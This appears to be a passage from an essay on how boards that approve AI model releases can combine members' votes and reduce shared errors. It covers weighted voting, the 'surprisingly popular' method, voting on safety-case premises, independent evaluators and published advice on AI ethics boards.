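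An oversight board will rarely have judged enough cases with known answers to measure its members' competence, so a few lucky votes could give a mediocre judge a large weight. The formula also gives anyone with a competence below 0.5 a negative weight, so their votes would count for the opposite side. Romaniega Sancho avoids this by giving everyone a weight of at least 1, up to a fixed maximum.

Even accurate weights fail when errors are correlated, because the formula weights each member separately. Suppose nine members each have a competence of 0.7, but six of them always vote alike because they trust the same laboratory. The formula gives all nine the same weight, so the six always win and the board is right 70% of the time, no better than one member. If the board counts the six as one vote, it has four independent votes. At least three of these are right 65.2% of the time and they tie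 26.5% of the time, so if a coin toss breaks ties, the board is right 78.4% of the time.

Counting the six as one vote could also lower the board's accuracy, from 90% to about 85% if their laboratory is excellent and they are right 90% of the time. The board would do best to treat the six as one voter with more weight than each of the others. It would then be right about 91% of the time, because the other three would outvote the six only when all three disagreed with them.

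It is also hard to tell from a few votes whether members belong to a bloc or tend to be right about the same easy cases. A board could more easily limit how many seats go to people who depend on the same laboratory, employer or funder. It would need to know where members get their information and money, but not how competent they are.

### Asking members to predict each other's votes

When most members share a mistake, the correct minority may know something the majority doesn't. In 2017, Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed a way to detect this. Each person answers a question and also predicts how others will answer. The group then picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one more people chose than the group predicted.

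In the best-known example of the "surprisingly popular" method, people say whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and predict how others will answer. Many wrongly say yes and expect others to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they also expect most others to say yes. "No" therefore gets more votes than predicted, so the method selects it. In tests on state capitals, general knowledge, medical diagnoses and art prices, the method made about 21% fewer errors than majority voting.

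On a nine-member board, six members might have read only a laboratory's favourable report, while the other three also know that the testing software crashed. The six vote to approve and predict that 90% of the board will do the same. The other three vote to refuse, but they know their colleagues are unaware of the crash, so they predict 75% approval. The average prediction is 85% approval, but only 67% of members approve. Refusal gets more votes than predicted, so under the "surprisingly popular" method the board rejects the model.

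The method would give the same result if the three had heard a false rumour about the crashes, because it assumes that people who believe they have special knowledge usually do. It also can't help if all nine trust the same faulty report, because nobody then knows what the others are missing. On a board of nine or fewer, one vote moves the result by at least 11 percentage points. A member who wants a certain outcome can also make it look surprisingly popular by predicting little support for it. A board might do better to treat a surprising result as a reason to ask the minority what it knows, instead of using the formula to make the decision.

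### Voting on a safety case's premises

Developers increasingly justify a release with a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough. A board can vote on the argument's conclusion or on each of its premises, and the two methods may produce contradictory results. For example, the argument might be that a model should be released only if its tests are reliable and its safeguards work.

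| Member | Are the tests reliable? | Do the safeguards work? | Should the board approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Even when every board member is consistent, a majority can accept each premise of an argument while a majority rejects its conclusion. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox because it can arise when several judges decide a case together.

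Voting on the conclusion is the more cautious method here. Suppose three members each judge either premise correctly 70% of the time, with independent errors. If both premises are true, the board approves the model 61% of the time when it votes on the premises and 49% when it votes on the conclusion. If one premise is false, it wrongly approves the model 17% and 11% of the time, respectively. The better method therefore depends on the harm of each error, and the board should choose it before anyone knows how members will vote.

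Recording votes on the premises is useful whichever method the board uses to decide. It can reveal that all members accepted the tests because of one report, even though they disagreed about the safeguards. People can also check these judgements sooner than the overall decision. For example, an engineer could discover within weeks that a test was faulty. But the developer usually writes the safety case, and if the case leaves out a premise, such as that nobody will steal the model, members who vote only on the listed premises may never consider it.

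### Procedures that tackle a shared cause

A voting formula can only combine the votes that members cast, but a board can also change the conditions that lead its members to make the same mistakes.

| Procedure | Cause it tackles | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed first judgements | Members following earlier speakers | A little time |
| Subpanels with different evidence | Reliance on one report | Several tests instead of one |
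| Independent evaluators | The developer's control over testing | Fees, and access to confidential systems |
| Random selection from a wide pool | Appointers choosing people like themselves, or friends | Less control over expertise |
| Recusal | A member's stake in a particular case | Lost knowledge |
| Long, non-renewable terms | The wish to be reappointed | Poor appointees stay longer |
| Funding outside the developer's control | Dependence on one payer | A tax, levy or agreement among funders |

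With **sealed first judgements**, each member writes down an estimate and the reasons for it before anyone speaks. The best evidence comes from the US drug committees, where unanimous votes became much less common once members stopped voting in turn, although those members still talked before they voted. The board could also eventually use the sealed judgements to estimate how accurate its members are and how closely their errors correlate. Votes after a discussion are less suitable for this because members have already influenced each other. The procedure fails if members have all read the same misleading report, or if they settle the matter privately beforehand.

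**Subpanels with different evidence.** In the earlier example, a laboratory's reports are misleading 20% of the time, so a board that relies on one report is right about 80% of the time. Suppose nine such members form three subpanels that each read a different report, with independent faults. If each subpanel casts one vote, the board is right 89% of the time. If the nine members vote individually after reading the three reports, the board is right 90% of the time. The benefit therefore comes from the three reports, not from voting by subpanel.

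This benefit disappears if one contractor's error affects all three reports. Subpanels can also miss a danger that is clear only from their combined evidence, so they should meet to compare findings before the final vote.

Strong evidence for using independent evaluators comes from pollution control. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. Smokestack readings are also much easier to recheck than an AI model's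 hidden abilities.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments authorise several private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers that chose to take part would gain protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance, which could produce more varied tests than a single regulator would. But if each developer needs only one certifier, its board may still depend on one set of tests, and the developer has a reason to choose a lenient certifier. Ball includes safeguards against certifiers lowering their standards to attract developers.

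**Random selection from a wide pool.** Drawing members by lot makes it harder for a developer to fill a board with sympathetic people, but it doesn't guarantee a balanced board. If ten of the 30 people in a pool have ties to the developer, a random board of five will have a majority with such ties 19% of the time. Drawing a fixed number of members from each group prevents this. Random selection also helps little if everyone in the pool has similar training and relies on the same sources, which is a risk in a small field like AI safety. There seems to be no direct evidence on whether random selection would make an AI board more accurate.

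**Recusal** means that a member with a stake in a case doesn't vote on it. On the drug committees, removing such members' votes rarely changed the outcome, and keeping them off the committees seemed to reduce the committees' expertise. A board could limit this loss by letting a recused member answer colleagues' questions before leaving the room. It must also decide whether recusals change the number of approvals required. If a five-member board always needs three approvals and two members step aside, all three remaining members have to approve. Recusal doesn't help when every member depends on the same funder, or when members don't disclose their ties.

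**Long, non-renewable terms** give members less reason to please whoever makes appointments. Joanna Shepherd's 2009 study of US state supreme courts found that judges who needed a governor or legislature to reappoint them were more likely to side with those branches in court, especially as their reappointment approached. AI boards are different in that former members may want jobs with the developer, so long terms might need to come with a temporary ban on working there afterwards. Members' technical knowledge can also become outdated during a long term.

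The Gujarat experiment also supports funding a board from outside the developer's control, because the auditors' pay no longer came from the factories they inspected. A levy on all developers would prevent any one of them from cutting off a board that displeased it, but members might still hesitate to recommend strict rules that the whole industry opposed. Adding members can also protect a board from outside influence. *A Capture Theory of Committees* finds that the best committee is larger when outsiders have more at stake in its decision. Adding members is expensive, though, if each one needs a salary and access to confidential tests.

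### Published advice on AI ethics boards

AI governance researchers Schuett, Reuel and Carlier have published advice on how AI companies should design ethics boards. They caution that no single design suits every company, and they reason mostly from existing boards because nobody has run experiments on different designs.

They recommend that a member be removed only by a special majority and for a special reason, never as punishment for the member's decisions. They prefer indirect funding, such as money that a company pays into a trust several years in advance. They also warn that a company may withhold or slant information, so a board should combine several sources and cross-check the important points.

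A board with too high a voting threshold may be unable to adopt some decisions, which would bias it toward inaction. Inaction blocks a model's release if the board must approve it first, but allows the release if it goes ahead unless the board stops it. Suppose a nine-member board needs six votes to halt a release. Four members who favour the release can then let it through. If each member judges correctly 70% of the time and errs independently, 27% of dangerous models will be released, compared with 2.5% if a release needs six approvals.

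Correlated errors complicate some of their advice. They favour letting a board appoint its own new members, since this makes it more independent of the company. But it may also lead members to choose people who think like themselves. They point out that an outside board could serve several companies and learn from each. It could also repeat the same mistake at each, as a shared testing contractor can.

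They also doubt the value of a board commissioning its own audit if the company would have paid for one anyway, since the board would only be double-checking the work at high cost. That is a fair objection to a second audit that repeats the same test, but not to one that uses a different method or tester.

They want members to have technical, ethical and legal expertise and to differ in gender, race and geography. They don't discuss whether members would draw on separate evidence, which matters more for a factual vote. Their point about members' time is more helpful here. Axon's former ethics board held only two official meetings a year, and none of the outside boards they examined seems to have required full-time work. Members with so little time would struggle to look beyond the company's summary.
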